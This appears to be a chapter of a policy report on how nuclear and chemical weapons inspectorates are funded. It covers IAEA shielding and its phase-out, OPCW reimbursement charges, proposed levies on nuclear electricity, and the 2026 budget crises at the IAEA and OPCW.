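### What the relief cost in 1984

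Later amendments made the relief more generous, and by 1984 most shielded members paid the amount they had owed for 1976, however much the safeguards budget grew. The IAEA's *The Financing of Safeguards* (1990), a working group's report, reproduces the calculation for 1984, when safeguards cost $32.4 million.

The shielded members held 9.86 percent of the base rates, which would have come to $3.19 million. Their frozen dues added up to only $0.47 million, or 1.465 percent of the cost. The other 36 members, whose base rates totalled 90.14 percent, had to cover the remaining 98.535 percent. The IAEA multiplied each of their rates by the same number:

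coefficient = 98.53537 / 90.14 = 1.093137

Shielding raised the American share of safeguards costs from 25 to 27.33 percent, or from $8.09 million to $8.84 million, and Japan's share from 10.33 to 11.29 percent. The 36 full payers included Gabon, Kuwait, Libya and Saudi Arabia, whose incomes per head were too high for relief, and the Holy See, which paid $3,537.

The relief cost the full payers about $2.7 million in total, a small sum for governments of their size. Its effect on budget growth was probably more important. Because the shielded members' dues were frozen, the other 36 members paid for every additional dollar spent on inspection, and the United States alone paid 27.7 cents of it.

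Several shielded members resisted larger safeguards budgets, although the three-state illustration suggested that a member that pays nothing towards an increase should want one. In a board debate recorded in the IAEA's *The Financing of Safeguards* (1989), Mexico threatened to oppose by all available means any growth in safeguards at the expense of other activities, and Brazil and Venezuela raised similar concerns. The whole budget was under zero real growth, so more inspections could mean less technical cooperation, which these countries cared about most and which shielding did not protect.

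### The search for another formula

From 1984 to 1990, governments proposed at least five ways to replace or repair the arrangement. The proposals differed most on who should pay when safeguards costs rose faster than inflation.

| Proposal | Dues of shielded members | Who pays for growth beyond inflation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Venezuela, 1984 | Frozen at the 1976 amount | The full payers |
| United States, 1984 | The 1984 amount, rising in step with safeguards spending | All members |
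| Belgium, 1985 | Frozen; a 1990 update added inflation | Mainly the nuclear-armed states |
| Indonesian chairman of the board, 1986 | 2.5 percent of safeguards, within an expected limit of $1.2–1.5 million | Mainly the full payers |
| Italy, 1990 | The 1976 amount plus inflation | Full payers whose nuclear industries gave them designated seats on the board |

Developing countries backed Venezuela's proposal for years. The American proposal would have used the UN's income limit, updated every three years, to decide which states received relief. It would have excluded the ten largest payers regardless of income and given states that lost relief five years to adjust. These rules would have kept the list of eligible states current. Members had frozen the list in 1983, and Italy complained that its criteria had been somewhat arbitrary to begin with and that the freeze had practically nullified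 them.

Belgium based its proposal on the burden of being inspected. The IAEA's secretariat estimated that extending full inspection to the nuclear-armed states, which the NPT exempts, would cost another $75 million. In Belgium's experience, every dollar the IAEA spent on inspections cost the inspected country at least another dollar. The nuclear-armed states therefore saved at least $75 million, and Belgium thought it fair that they should pay for real growth in the budget. It described this argument as economic rather than political.

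In the 1989 debate, the United States and France both wanted purely economic criteria. The American governor rejected "politically motivated criteria" that had nothing to do with a member's capacity to pay. This position suited both countries because they had nuclear weapons, but states without such weapons also defended ability to pay. Argentina's governor conceded that it might sound logical for users of the safeguards system to bear most of its cost, but objected that the IAEA and the United Nations charged members by ability to pay, not by how much they used the services. Denmark added that safeguards served all members, whether or not they produced nuclear electricity.

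That year the board agreed on one small change, which was to let the shielded members' dues rise with prices from 1990 to 1992. China said the increase would make its relief worthless within a few years, but did not block it. Switzerland wanted to limit the change to one year because it feared that a longer one would let everyone put off a lasting solution.

A working group on that lasting solution started with an informal paper from Cuba. Besides income, Cuba listed possession of nuclear weapons, the number of nuclear plants, nuclear power's share of a country's electricity, the proportion of its plants under safeguards and the number of days that inspectors spent there. On 14 May 1990 the group agreed by consensus on six principles:

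1. All members have the right and the duty to help pay for safeguards.
2. Some members receive shielding, according to their ability to pay.
3. Specific criteria determine how much each member contributes.
4. A member may decline its relief.
5. A new arrangement lasts for a reasonable period and has "dynamic features", meaning that dues can change with circumstances.
6. Voluntary contributions may pay for certain safeguards activities.

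The first principle ruled out exempting any state from paying, and the fifth was a step away from permanently frozen dues. The third left the main dispute unresolved because there was no agreement on the criteria. The six principles do not include India's proposal on economy in safeguards spending or Cuba's proposal to link spending to efficiency, although the group did ask for the board's attention to be drawn to effectiveness and efficiency.

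### Phasing out shielding

Between 1995 and 2003 the General Conference adopted three resolutions that led to the present phase-out. The resolutions replaced frozen sums with a rising percentage of each member's base rate. The members divided the shielded states into four categories, broadly from richer to poorer, and gave the poorer states more time. The table combines the 2026 scale with the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Members' Contributions Towards the Regular Budget for 2010* (2009).

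| Category | Examples | Phase-out | Percentage of base rate paid in 2010 | In 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Greece, Portugal, South Korea | 2006–2012 (7 years) | 85.7 | 100 |
| 2 | Brazil, Mexico, Saudi Arabia | 2008–2019 (12 years) | 62.5 | 100 |
| 3 | China, India, Poland | 2008–2024 (17 years) | 58.8 | 100 |
| 4 | Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Viet Nam | 2008–2032 (25 years) | 56.0 | 88 |

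All the percentages fit a straight line that starts at one half. In year *n* of a phase-out lasting *N* years, a member pays:

percentage of base rate = 50 + 50 × *n*/*N*

For the poorest category, 2026 is year 19 of 25, which puts the figure at 88 percent. It reaches 100 percent in 2032. The 41 members still in this category are mostly least developed countries, and their base rates add up to only 0.344 percent. All the relief remaining in 2026 is therefore worth about €71,000, and it raises the American share of the regular budget by 0.005 of a percentage point. In 2010 the relief cost the United States about €1.75 million.

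China's case shows why the timetable mattered. In 2010 it paid less than three fifths of its base rate towards safeguards, but that base rate was only 2.569 percent. With the same discount in 2026, it would save €13.7 million a year, and the 32 unshielded members would make up the difference. Because the end date was already settled, nobody had to negotiate ending the discount for a country that had become the second-largest payer.

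But the timetable did not adjust for how fast each country grew. Estonia, Lithuania and Poland had until 2024 to reach their full rates, while Brazil and Argentina, which are now poorer per head, had only until 2019. Updating the threshold every few years, as the United States proposed in 1984, would have avoided this, but countries near the threshold would have been less sure of their future dues.

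The phase-out has changed the distribution of dues much less than changes in national income have, which affect IAEA dues through the UN scale. The shares below cover the whole regular budget after the safeguards adjustment. The 2026 shares come from the scale the Director General submitted to the General Conference, counting one euro as one dollar.

| Member | Share in 2010 | Share in 2026 | Dues in 2026 |
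| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 25.559% | 25.005% | €109.8 million |
| China | 2.159% | 19.242% | €84.5 million |
| Japan | 16.372% | 6.667% | €29.3 million |
| Germany | 8.447% | 5.475% | €24.0 million |
| United Kingdom | 6.541% | 3.839% | €16.9 million |
| France | 6.206% | 3.711% | €16.3 million |
| Italy | 5.001% | 2.706% | €11.9 million |

### Choosing between the formulas

A formula for dues should be fair and predictable, and should not reward behaviour that makes verification harder. Ability to pay does reasonably well on all three counts. It is fair in that a euro matters less to a rich country, although it ignores who gains most from inspections and who makes them necessary. It is predictable in the short term because the UN sets rates for three years at a time. Over longer periods a country's rate can change a great deal, as China's and Japan's have, but roughly in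 line with its means to pay. Turning inspectors away does not reduce dues based on national income, and no government will shrink its economy to reduce them.

Frozen dues are the most predictable option for the states that have them, but they shift the uncertainty to all other states and become less fair as countries grow richer. After more than thirty years, the IAEA arrived at a percentage discount with an end date. This provides relief without either problem, and the recipients still pay part of each increase.

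Charging for **possession of nuclear weapons** has a strong claim to fairness, given the NPT's exemption for the states that have them. But the formula depends on a list of states that can be incomplete or become outdated. The list in Belgium's 1985 proposal included the Ukrainian and Byelorussian Soviet republics, which became independent in 1991 and gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory within a few years. It omitted India, which had tested a nuclear device in 1974. The larger problem is that the formula would give nuclear-armed states, including some of the most powerful members of the board, good reason to oppose budget growth. At 1984 base rates, the United States would have paid about 52 cents of every dollar of real growth under Belgium's proposal, nearly double what it paid under the existing rules. Italy's plan to charge the holders of designated seats has a similar weakness.

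**Nuclear capacity** is easy to measure, because governments publish their reactor counts and electricity output. States with large nuclear industries also depend more on the trade that safeguards make acceptable. But the number of power stations is a poor guide to the risk of a weapons programme. Argentina told the board in 1989 that the plants of primary interest were the few that enrich uranium, separate plutonium or handle these materials in quantity. A formula based on electricity would charge countries with many ordinary reactors a lot, and a country with one small enrichment plant very little.

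A formula based on **inspector-days** follows the actual cost most closely but gives states the worst incentives. A government that paid for each visit could justify asking for fewer on grounds of cost. Mexico, which paid nothing extra for inspections, still told the board that four a year seemed excessive for a country with one power reactor and two research reactors. The bills would also be hard to predict. In 1990 the IAEA expected its planned inspection effort to grow from 10,900 days in 1991 to 13,700 in 2000, or to 18,300 if every state without nuclear weapons accepted full inspection. An unexplained discrepancy at a single plant could also raise its country's bill at short notice.

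Such a formula would also have penalised the most cooperative states. Japan was the first country to volunteer for IAEA safeguards, in 1959, and by 1970 it had almost a third of the facilities the IAEA inspected.

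## Charging the inspected state or the industry

The IAEA does not bill members for their own inspections, but states have made the inspected party pay directly in several other arrangements, usually because that party had built the weapons or because each side was inspecting the other. These arrangements raised modest sums and worked best when the payer could not withhold the money. A charge on the nuclear industry could raise far more, but governments have never adopted one. Under such a charge, some governments would pay several times their present share, and all would lose some control over the budget.

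### Owners of chemical weapons

Under Article IV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that has chemical weapons pays to destroy them. It also pays for the inspectors who check the storage sites and destruction plants, "unless the Executive Council decides otherwise". Article V has the same rule for factories that made the weapons. Inspections of ordinary chemical plants are funded from general dues, so neither the company nor its government is billed for them.

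The treaty makes one exception, for two states that inspect each other's destruction under their own agreement. The council can then limit the OPCW to supplementary checks, which all members pay for on the UN scale. The United States and the Soviet Union signed such an agreement in 1990, but it never entered into force, so the United States and Russia both owed the full charge.

Each year a possessor state sends the OPCW its plans for destroying its chemical weapons. The secretariat estimates how many inspections the plans will require and enters the expected repayments in the budget as income. It pays for the inspections from its general fund, then invoices the state, which has 90 days to pay. *Chemical Weapons* (2002), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, shows that this system worked badly in its first years. The table gives the report's figures in millions of 2001 dollars.

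| | Expected in the budget | Invoiced | Collected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1997–1998 | 8.2 | 5.9 | 0.2 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| 2001 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Total | 23.5 | 15.1 | 12.1 |

The OPCW never invoiced about a third of the money it expected, because destruction plants opened late or broke down and there was less to inspect. The State Department estimated that possessors' plans overstated their activity by 30 percent or more. When they were invoiced, the United States and Russia often took several years to pay because both governments had trouble finding a budget to pay from. The OPCW also sent some invoices late or with mistakes, and states withheld payment until it corrected them. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, counted eleven states that owed reimbursements in 2001, of which China, France, Iran, Japan, South Korea and the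 United Kingdom had paid in full.

The shortfall most affected inspections that had nothing to do with the debtors. In 2001 the OPCW carried out only 75 of its 132 planned industry inspections (57 percent), but 125 of 161 at weapons sites (78 percent). When money was short, it cut industry inspections first because nobody would reimburse it for them. Late payment was only part of the problem, as the budgets had also underestimated staff costs. But in 2005 the American ambassador, Eric Javits, blamed over-optimistic forecasts of reimbursements for forcing the OPCW to "savagely cut" its other work in 2001, according to Scoop, a New Zealand news site.

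Some possessors did not pay at all. The OPCW's *Cash Situation and the Use of the Working Capital Fund* (2020) lists €6.6 million in unpaid inspection invoices, of which €3.7 million dated from 2014. Syria, which had joined the convention during its civil war, owed €4.4 million, the United States €1.6 million, Libya €0.5 million and Iraq €0.1 million. Inspected states are often poor, hostile or at war when they give up their weapons, which makes them less likely to pay.

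Even a solvent state's bill could vary widely from year to year. The Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* (2021) puts the American charge at €3.5 million in fiscal year 2018 and €352,000 in fiscal year 2019. American dues stayed between €14.4 million and €14.8 million.

The OPCW's income from possessor states has now almost ended. In its 2006 budget, the OPCW expected €5.4 million from them, about 7 percent of its income. The United States, the last state with declared stocks, finished destroying them in 2023, according to the OPCW (2024). For 2026 the OPCW expects €247,835, or 0.3 percent of its spending. The work has ended too, so the decline is not a fault in itself, but it would have been a serious problem if the OPCW had relied on this money to pay a large part of its permanent staff.

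There is little sign that the charge led possessor states to resist inspections, which was the main worry about charging for inspector-days at the IAEA. The charge was probably too small to matter compared with the cost of destroying the weapons, which was tens of billions of dollars for the American stockpile.

### Iraq's oil money

After the 1991 Gulf War the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Resolution 687 set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to carry out inspections alongside the IAEA. Two months later Resolution 699 made Iraq liable for the full cost.

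For several years this liability produced little money, because Iraq was under an oil embargo and rejected an offer to sell some oil under UN control. UNSCOM relied on contributions from governments, which lent it many of its experts. In 1992 Resolution 778 also required governments to hand over Iraqi oil money they had frozen.

Regular payments began only with the oil-for-food programme, which the council created in Resolution 986. From December 1996, buyers of Iraqi oil paid into an account that the United Nations controlled. Most of the money bought food, medicine and other civilian goods, and 30 percent went at first to victims of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Weapons inspection received 0.8 percent. Iraq could initially sell $2 billion of oil every 180 days, which gave the inspectors:

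0.008 × $2 billion = $16 million every 180 days

The council later raised and then removed this limit. Iraq sold about $64 billion of oil under the programme, and 0.8 percent of that is roughly $500 million.

Iraq never held the oil money, so it could not withhold it. The money also helped make the inspectors more independent. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq, and the commission's dependence on experts lent by governments made the charge easier to believe. UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM, used the oil money to employ its own staff under UN contracts.

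But the income did not depend on how much inspecting was done. UNSCOM's inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not admit their successors until November 2002, yet the 0.8 percent kept coming in throughout. After the invasion of 2003, Iraq's new governments resented paying for an inspectorate that no longer inspected anything in their country. The council closed UNMOVIC in 2007 and returned the remaining funds to Iraq.

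This method is hard to copy. The Security Council could take the money at source because Iraq had lost a war and depended on a single export that other countries could block. Even so, controlling Iraq's revenue did not get inspectors into the country.

### Reciprocal inspections between two states

Under New START, in force from 2011 to 2026, the United States and Russia avoided a common budget by inspecting each other. The treaty limited their long-range nuclear weapons and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The inspecting side employed its own inspectors, flew them to an agreed airport and paid for its aircraft's fuel and servicing there. The host provided transport, meals, lodging and escorts.

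The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 had a different rule for permanent monitoring, which required the inspecting side to pay for its inspectors' meals, lodging and transport. For 13 years, American inspectors lived outside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived outside one at Magna in Utah.

Neither treaty had a joint budget, so there is no single figure for what verification cost. No government could fall into arrears, and each could train more inspectors without asking the other to pay. Since each side both hosted and carried out inspections, it had little to gain from making them expensive.

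The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START before suspending them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In 2022 Russia refused to resume them, arguing that Western sanctions on flights and visas kept its own inspectors from travelling on equal terms. The wider cause was the war in Ukraine, but Russia could use this practical complaint because each state had to transport its own inspectors.

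Reciprocity also becomes unwieldy as membership grows. If every pair of *n* states has its own inspection arrangement, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 arrangements, which is one for two states and 16,110 for the IAEA's 180 members. Most of those members could not afford their own inspectorate.

### Inspectorates that neighbours pay for

In Europe and South America, groups of neighbouring states run their own nuclear inspectorates and pay for them jointly. The Euratom Treaty of 1957 requires what is now the European Commission to check that operators in member states use nuclear material as they have declared. The inspectors are Commission officials, and their work costs roughly €20 million a year on top of salaries. The money comes from the EU's general budget, to which members contribute largely according to national income, so Austria helps to pay for inspections in France even though it has no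 nuclear power stations of its own.

Argentina and Brazil founded their joint inspection agency, ABACC, in 1991, after each had given up a secretive nuclear programme that worried the other. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. The founding agreement requires the two governments to fund the agency equally. Their contributions total a few million dollars a year.

Splitting ABACC's budget equally between Brazil and Argentina ignores their ability to pay. The OPCW, which bases its dues on the UN scale, charged Brazil €2.0 million and Argentina €0.6 million for 2020. On that scale, Brazil would pay 76 percent of ABACC's budget. Equal standing in the agency probably mattered more to the two rivals. The equal split also leaves ABACC exposed if either country defaults. As of August 2020, neither had paid the OPCW anything for 2019 or 2020. Their unpaid dues for 2020 were about 4 percent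 of the OPCW's charges to members that year, but the same lapse at ABACC would have left it with no income. Yet ABACC has kept working for more than three decades, which suggests that both governments give it a higher priority.

The main weakness of these inspectorates is that outsiders may not trust them. During the NPT negotiations the Soviet Union objected that Euratom would amount to West Germany and its allies inspecting themselves. The compromise let the IAEA use Euratom's work while still drawing its own conclusions, and the IAEA later made a similar agreement with Argentina, Brazil and ABACC. Members of Euratom and ABACC therefore pay for the regional body as well as their IAEA dues. In return they get inspectors they trust, and Argentina and Brazil also get a regular view of each other's plants.

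### Proposals to charge the nuclear industry

Governments pay under these arrangements. Thomas Shea, an American safeguards specialist, wanted companies and private donors to contribute as well. In *Financing IAEA Verification of the NPT*, Shea (2006) noted that the IAEA had spent only $121 million on nuclear verification in 2005. Governments resisted increases partly because they had other uses for the money and partly because they did not want international organisations to become more powerful. He hoped a steady outside income would let governments argue about how to spend money rather than how to raise it.

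One of his ideas was an endowment, a fund that the IAEA would invest and whose returns it would spend. He pointed to Harvard University's, then worth about $26 billion. If a fund pays out 4 percent a year, covering the IAEA's verification budget for 2026 would require:

€171.4 million / 0.04 = €4.3 billion

The Nuclear Threat Initiative had just pledged an exceptional gift of $50 million for the reserve bank of reactor fuel. Invested at 4 percent, that sum would have earned $2 million a year.

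Shea also suggested that companies selling nuclear plants abroad should supply the inspection equipment. The seller, the future operator and the IAEA would design the safeguards together, and the plant's price would include the cameras and sensors. For as long as the seller helped to run or maintain the plant, it would keep the equipment up to the IAEA's needs. Shea also wanted the safeguards system to stop the plant if it recorded something abnormal. The added cost would be tiny beside the price of a reactor, and designing the equipment into a new plant is easier than adding it later. But the proposal doesn't cover staff, who take up most of the IAEA's budget. Inspectors would also need their own way to check that nobody had tampered with instruments that the inspected side had bought and installed.

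Shea's most ambitious proposal was a surcharge on nuclear electricity. American utilities were already paying the government a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour to dispose of spent fuel. Shea preferred to charge a fixed percentage of a price, because every country would pay the same rate and the income would rise with inflation without new negotiations. He estimated that 1 percent of generating costs would raise $700 million a year in the United States alone.

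That estimate looks too high. American reactors produced nearly 800 billion kilowatt-hours in 2005, so $700 million comes to about 0.09 cents per kilowatt-hour. That would be 1 percent of the cost only if generation cost 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is closer to what customers paid for delivered power. Fuel and operation cost about 2 cents, and 1 percent of that would raise roughly $160 million, still more than the IAEA spent on verification worldwide that year.

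Findlay credits a more modest example to the Australian safeguards expert John Carlson. A charge of 0.015 cents per kilowatt-hour on the world's nuclear electricity would have raised $360 million in 2014. The IAEA's whole regular budget that year was $377 million, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA could benefit from non-state funding, says report*. A household that used 4,000 kilowatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year would have paid 60 cents.

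Private donations have produced much less. Findlay found that most of the IAEA's attempts to raise money from outside donors had been disappointing. A 2015 partnership with the Gates Foundation on nutrition brought the agency no money. The UN's environment programme had 32 full-time staff working with banks and insurers, but private sources supplied only 2.5 percent of its budget in 2012. The CTBTO had said it was open to private funding but apparently received none.

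People who favoured private funding also tended to propose it for work other than inspections. World Nuclear News describes a working group from 17 countries, including former IAEA officials, that urged the IAEA to seek funds from companies and foundations. The group limited its advice to nuclear security and technical cooperation. Findlay likewise argued that an endowment should pay for exceptional needs, not normal running costs.

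### Why governments did not adopt a levy

A levy on electricity would change who pays. Suppose that it had to cover the IAEA's verification budget for 2026, and that the world's reactors produce about 2.7 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, as they did in 2024:

rate = €171.4 million / 2.7 trillion kWh = €0.000063 per kWh

The table compares what this would cost six states, based on approximate 2024 output, with what they would pay at their 2026 shares of IAEA dues.

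| State | Nuclear output, billion kWh | Levy | At 2026 share of dues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 780 | €50 million | €43 million |
| China | 420 | €27 million | €33 million |
| France | 360 | €23 million | €6 million |
| Japan | 85 | €5 million | €11 million |
| Germany | 0 | €0 | €9 million |
| Italy | 0 | €0 | €5 million |

If states were charged by their share of nuclear output, France would pay almost four times its current dues, while Germany and Italy would pay nothing. Using 2014 figures, Findlay found that China would pay slightly more. It would now pay less than its current dues, because they have grown faster than its share of nuclear output. Findlay thought no state was likely to accept an increase, since most already considered their share too large.

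Electricity is also a poor measure of who benefits. Japan shut down all its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011. It would have owed nothing under a levy while they were shut down, but inspectors still had to check its plants and fuel. Italy buys French nuclear power, and Australia exports uranium that it can sell more easily because safeguards reassure people about where it goes. Some environmentalists would also object to a charge on a low-carbon source of power.

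Findlay considered limiting the charge to the cost of safeguards in each country. But this would largely spare the nuclear-armed states. China, with the fastest-growing reactor fleet, would pay little extra while South Korea and Japan paid more. A formula based on the number and size of plants would avoid this, but developing countries might still see the charge as a tax on technology they were trying to acquire.

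Shea suggested writing a surcharge into the IAEA's Statute, but an amendment takes effect only after two thirds of all members accept it, which can take many years. In 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment to allow two-year budgets. Hardly anyone opposed it, but Findlay was still urging members to ratify it in 2016.

The most basic reason was probably that large payers would have lost some control over the IAEA. They use the annual argument over dues to hold down spending and to discourage the agency from taking on new tasks. A levy that rose automatically with electricity prices would take away that leverage. Shea saw this as the levy's main advantage, but it was a drawback for the governments that would have had to approve it.

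The Euratom Treaty set up a supply agency for nuclear fuel and allowed a charge on fuel transactions to cover the agency's running costs. In 1960 the European Community postponed the charge indefinitely and paid those costs from public funds. Coal and steel producers, however, did pay a levy from 1953, to a European authority that regulated their industry. Its founding treaty capped the rate at 1 percent of the value of production unless governments agreed to more. An industry levy for an international body is therefore possible, but in that case six neighbouring states had already given the authority unusual powers over their companies.

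### Would the payer control the inspector?

A common objection to industry funding is that an inspectorate may go easy on the companies that pay it, which economists call capture. The risk is greatest when a company can choose its inspector or decide how much to pay, because an inspector who reports bad news may then lose the contract.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For a random group of factories, they assigned the auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories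 cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the method of payment alone mattered. But it suggests that an inspection body can take its money from an industry and still report honestly if companies control neither the choice of inspector nor the fee.

A compulsory levy at a fixed rate meets the second condition, because a utility that disliked an inspection report would still owe the same amount. In this respect a levy is safer than a donation, and even than dues from a large state that can pay late with little penalty. Under the IAEA's 2015 guidelines, partners acquire no special access to its decisions and no right to influence them, but an unhappy donor can still decline to give again.

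Even a fixed rate can change, however, and companies can fight it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the firms it licenses. They cannot refuse to pay, but they complained for years about rising fees, and in 2019 Congress capped the annual fee for power reactors. Utilities and state regulators went to court over the fuel-disposal charge that Shea took as his model, because the government had no plan for a repository. They won, and the government reduced the charge to zero in 2014. Both disputes were about the size of the fee, and neither shows that anyone weakened an inspection. A verification levy would be safer from such pressure if changing the rate required a broad majority of member states.

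An inspectorate that depended on a levy would also have a financial interest in the industry's growth. Any one plant would matter little. At Findlay's rate, a large reactor that produces 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year would bring in $1.2 million, so closing it would cost the IAEA about a third of one percent of the levy's yield. A general shutdown would cost much more, since Japan's reactors alone would have supplied about a ninth of the income before Fukushima. A reserve fund, or a levy that paid only part of the budget, would reduce this risk.

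The reply about discretion also leaves out the role of governments. Unless an international body could tax companies directly, utilities would pay their own treasuries, which would then have to send the money to Vienna. Even though utilities would have to pay, their governments could withhold the money as easily as they now withhold dues. The United Nations avoided this problem in Iraq by controlling the account that received the payments, but no major power is likely to accept that arrangement for its own electricity industry.

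## Fixing the budget and collecting the dues

A verification body can run short of money because its members approve too small a budget, or because they do not pay for the budget they approved. Members vote before the year begins, so the secretariat can plan around a low budget. It may not know that a payment is missing until its cash runs down, when it can cut only what it has not yet spent. Raising the budget automatically with prices would prevent much of the underbudgeting. To withstand missing payments, a body needs a far larger reserve than the IAEA or the OPCW keeps, because penalties for debtors take years to apply and the largest payers can often tolerate them.

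### Budgets that fall behind prices

The pressure for low budgets comes mainly from the Geneva Group of large contributors. According to the Russian news agency TASS, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi described the group in August 2026 as the top ten contributors. John Carlson and John Tilemann, two Australian specialists, wrote in The Korea Times that the group imposed zero real growth across the UN system, regardless of an agency's role or importance, and later moved to zero nominal growth.

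The difference between the two policies grows every year. If prices rise at a rate *i* and the budget stays fixed for *n* years, then:

remaining purchasing power = 1 / (1 + *i*)ⁿ

If prices rise by 3.8 percent a year, the rate the IAEA used for 2026 and 2027, a frozen budget loses 7 percent of its value in two years, 17 percent in five and 31 percent in ten.

Even a policy of zero real growth fails when members do not follow it in a year of high inflation. In September 2022 the IAEA's General Conference approved an increase of 1.7 percent for 2023. Prices were already rising much faster than that, and the Director General came back to ask for another 9.9 percent, which would have made 11.6 percent in all. A special session of the conference granted 4.9 percent, for a total of 6.6, as Mayhew and Kirsten describe. The operational budget for 2022 was €390.2 million, so the decision left the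 IAEA about €20 million short of standing still:

needed: €390.2 million × 1.116 = €435.5 million

approved: €415.9 million

This was a cut of 4.5 percent in real terms. It also lowered the starting point for later years, because members negotiate each budget as a change from the last one. The operational budget for 2026 is €436.1 million, almost exactly what the IAEA needed in 2023.

The squeeze looks milder over a longer period. According to Mayhew and Kirsten, the operational budget grew by 22 percent from 2014 to 2023, and the part for nuclear verification grew by 25 percent. Consumer prices in Austria, where most of the staff live, rose by about 30 percent, so the verification budget fell slightly in real terms.

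They also had more to check, because the amount of nuclear material under safeguards grew by roughly a fifth over those years, mostly from spent fuel accumulating at power stations. The number of facilities and other inspected places rose too, though probably by less than a tenth. On these rough figures, the IAEA had about a fifth less money in 2023 for each unit of material. That overstates the strain, since stored spent fuel needs little attention once inspectors have checked and sealed it. A new enrichment plant adds far more work per unit of material.

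### The case for restraint

The large payers have a reasonable argument for holding budgets down. A secretariat knows much better than governments which of its activities are worth their cost, but it has little reason to propose cuts, and members that pay tiny shares have little reason to demand them. A limit on the total budget makes managers choose between activities, so governments don't have to examine every post.

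There is some evidence that budget limits work. After members froze the IAEA's budget, the secretariat found savings, including in staff benefits, according to the European Union's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026), a statement to the agency's board. Grossi said in Washington that the Geneva Group's members privately agree with much of what the United States says about the UN. He was then running for UN Secretary-General and needed American support, so he may have slightly overstated their agreement.

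But an efficient inspectorate is hard to tell from one that is doing less. Waiting lists grow and patients complain when a hospital loses funding, but when a verification body drops an inspection, nothing visible happens unless the state was cheating, and perhaps not even then. A government that gets the same reassuring report every year for less money may conclude that it had been paying too much.

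A uniform limit also applies equally to an agency with too many administrators and one that has just taken on another country to inspect. Carlson and Tilemann call zero growth a blunt instrument for this reason and want contributors to judge each agency separately. They add that some governments held budgets down and then made voluntary payments for the programmes they considered vital, which suggests those governments thought the regular budget was too small.

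Members could keep some of this discipline with less harm by changing what happens when they disagree. Two thirds of those voting must approve any increase, even one that only matches inflation. If all 35 members of the IAEA's board vote, 12 can block it. The budget could instead rise each year with a published price index, less 1 percent for efficiency, unless two thirds voted otherwise. Under that rule, the IAEA's budget would have risen 10.6 percent in 2023. Large payers could still seek deeper cuts, but they would have to persuade the others. They would probably resist this rule, as they would a levy, because it would take away leverage they now have.

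### The cash crises of 2026

Members had been paying the IAEA late for years. According to Mayhew and Kirsten, they owed €95.1 million at the end of 2021, including €81.2 million for the regular budget, which was about a fifth of that budget for a year. The IAEA counts dues as a year in arrears only if they are still unpaid on 1 January of the following year, so a government can pay on 31 December without entering arrears, even if the agency ran out of cash in August.

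When the IAEA's board met from 8 to 12 June 2026, Grossi reported that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. The European Union noted that more than half the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not paid their dues for the year. Under the 2026 scale, the United States and China together owe about 45 percent of the dues, or €194 million. Carlson and Tilemann blame the crisis on late payment by the wealthiest members.

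The IAEA kept working through August. In early September Carlson and Tilemann said the crisis was continuing, but inspections were under way at Iran's Bushehr power station and staff were still at the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine. Members must have paid something over the summer, or the secretariat must have postponed enough spending to carry on.

The CTBTO's record at midyear was similar. According to its lists, 91 of its 187 members had paid their 2026 dues in full by 21 June, including Brazil, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. Another 28, including China and Russia, had paid in part, and the remaining 68, including the United States, had paid nothing.

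The number of members that pay or default is a poor guide to the cash position, though. The IAEA's 21 smallest payers together owe about €92,000 for 2026, which the agency spends in less than two hours. If all of them defaulted, inspections would not be noticeably affected. The United States alone owes more than a thousand times as much as those 21 combined.

The OPCW's crisis came later in the year and went further. On Friday 20 November its new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, emailed staff that the largest payer had not paid its full dues for 2026. The following Monday she told member states that the organisation was in a "precarious situation", with a quarter of its €83 million budget missing, according to Deutsch's *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Reuters, 2026). The OPCW had already spent its €8 million reserve. She asked every division to pause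 its operational activities from 1 December and review its plans for 2027, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026).

The pause threatened work in Syria. Since the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, inspectors and the Syrian authorities have found large quantities of chemical weapons that his government never declared, and they are preparing to destroy them. Donors pay part of the cost of deployments there, but Dallafior's email, as quoted by The Times of Israel, included activities "partly funded through voluntary contributions" in the pause. A trip that donors help fund can therefore still be cancelled if the regular budget cannot cover the rest.

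As of October, the United States had paid 20 percent of its €17 million. If it paid nothing more before the conference, it accounted for about two thirds of the gap:

€17 million × 0.8 = €13.6 million, out of a shortfall of about €20 million

Other members therefore owed more than €6 million between them.

Stopping operations for a month does little to close such a gap. The OPCW spends about €6.9 million a month. If staff costs make up three quarters of that, roughly the limit at the IAEA, everything else comes to about €1.7 million. Even halting all travel, equipment and services in December would therefore save less than a tenth of what members had not paid. The OPCW had to cover most of the gap by drawing on its reserve, using earlier savings or delaying bills.

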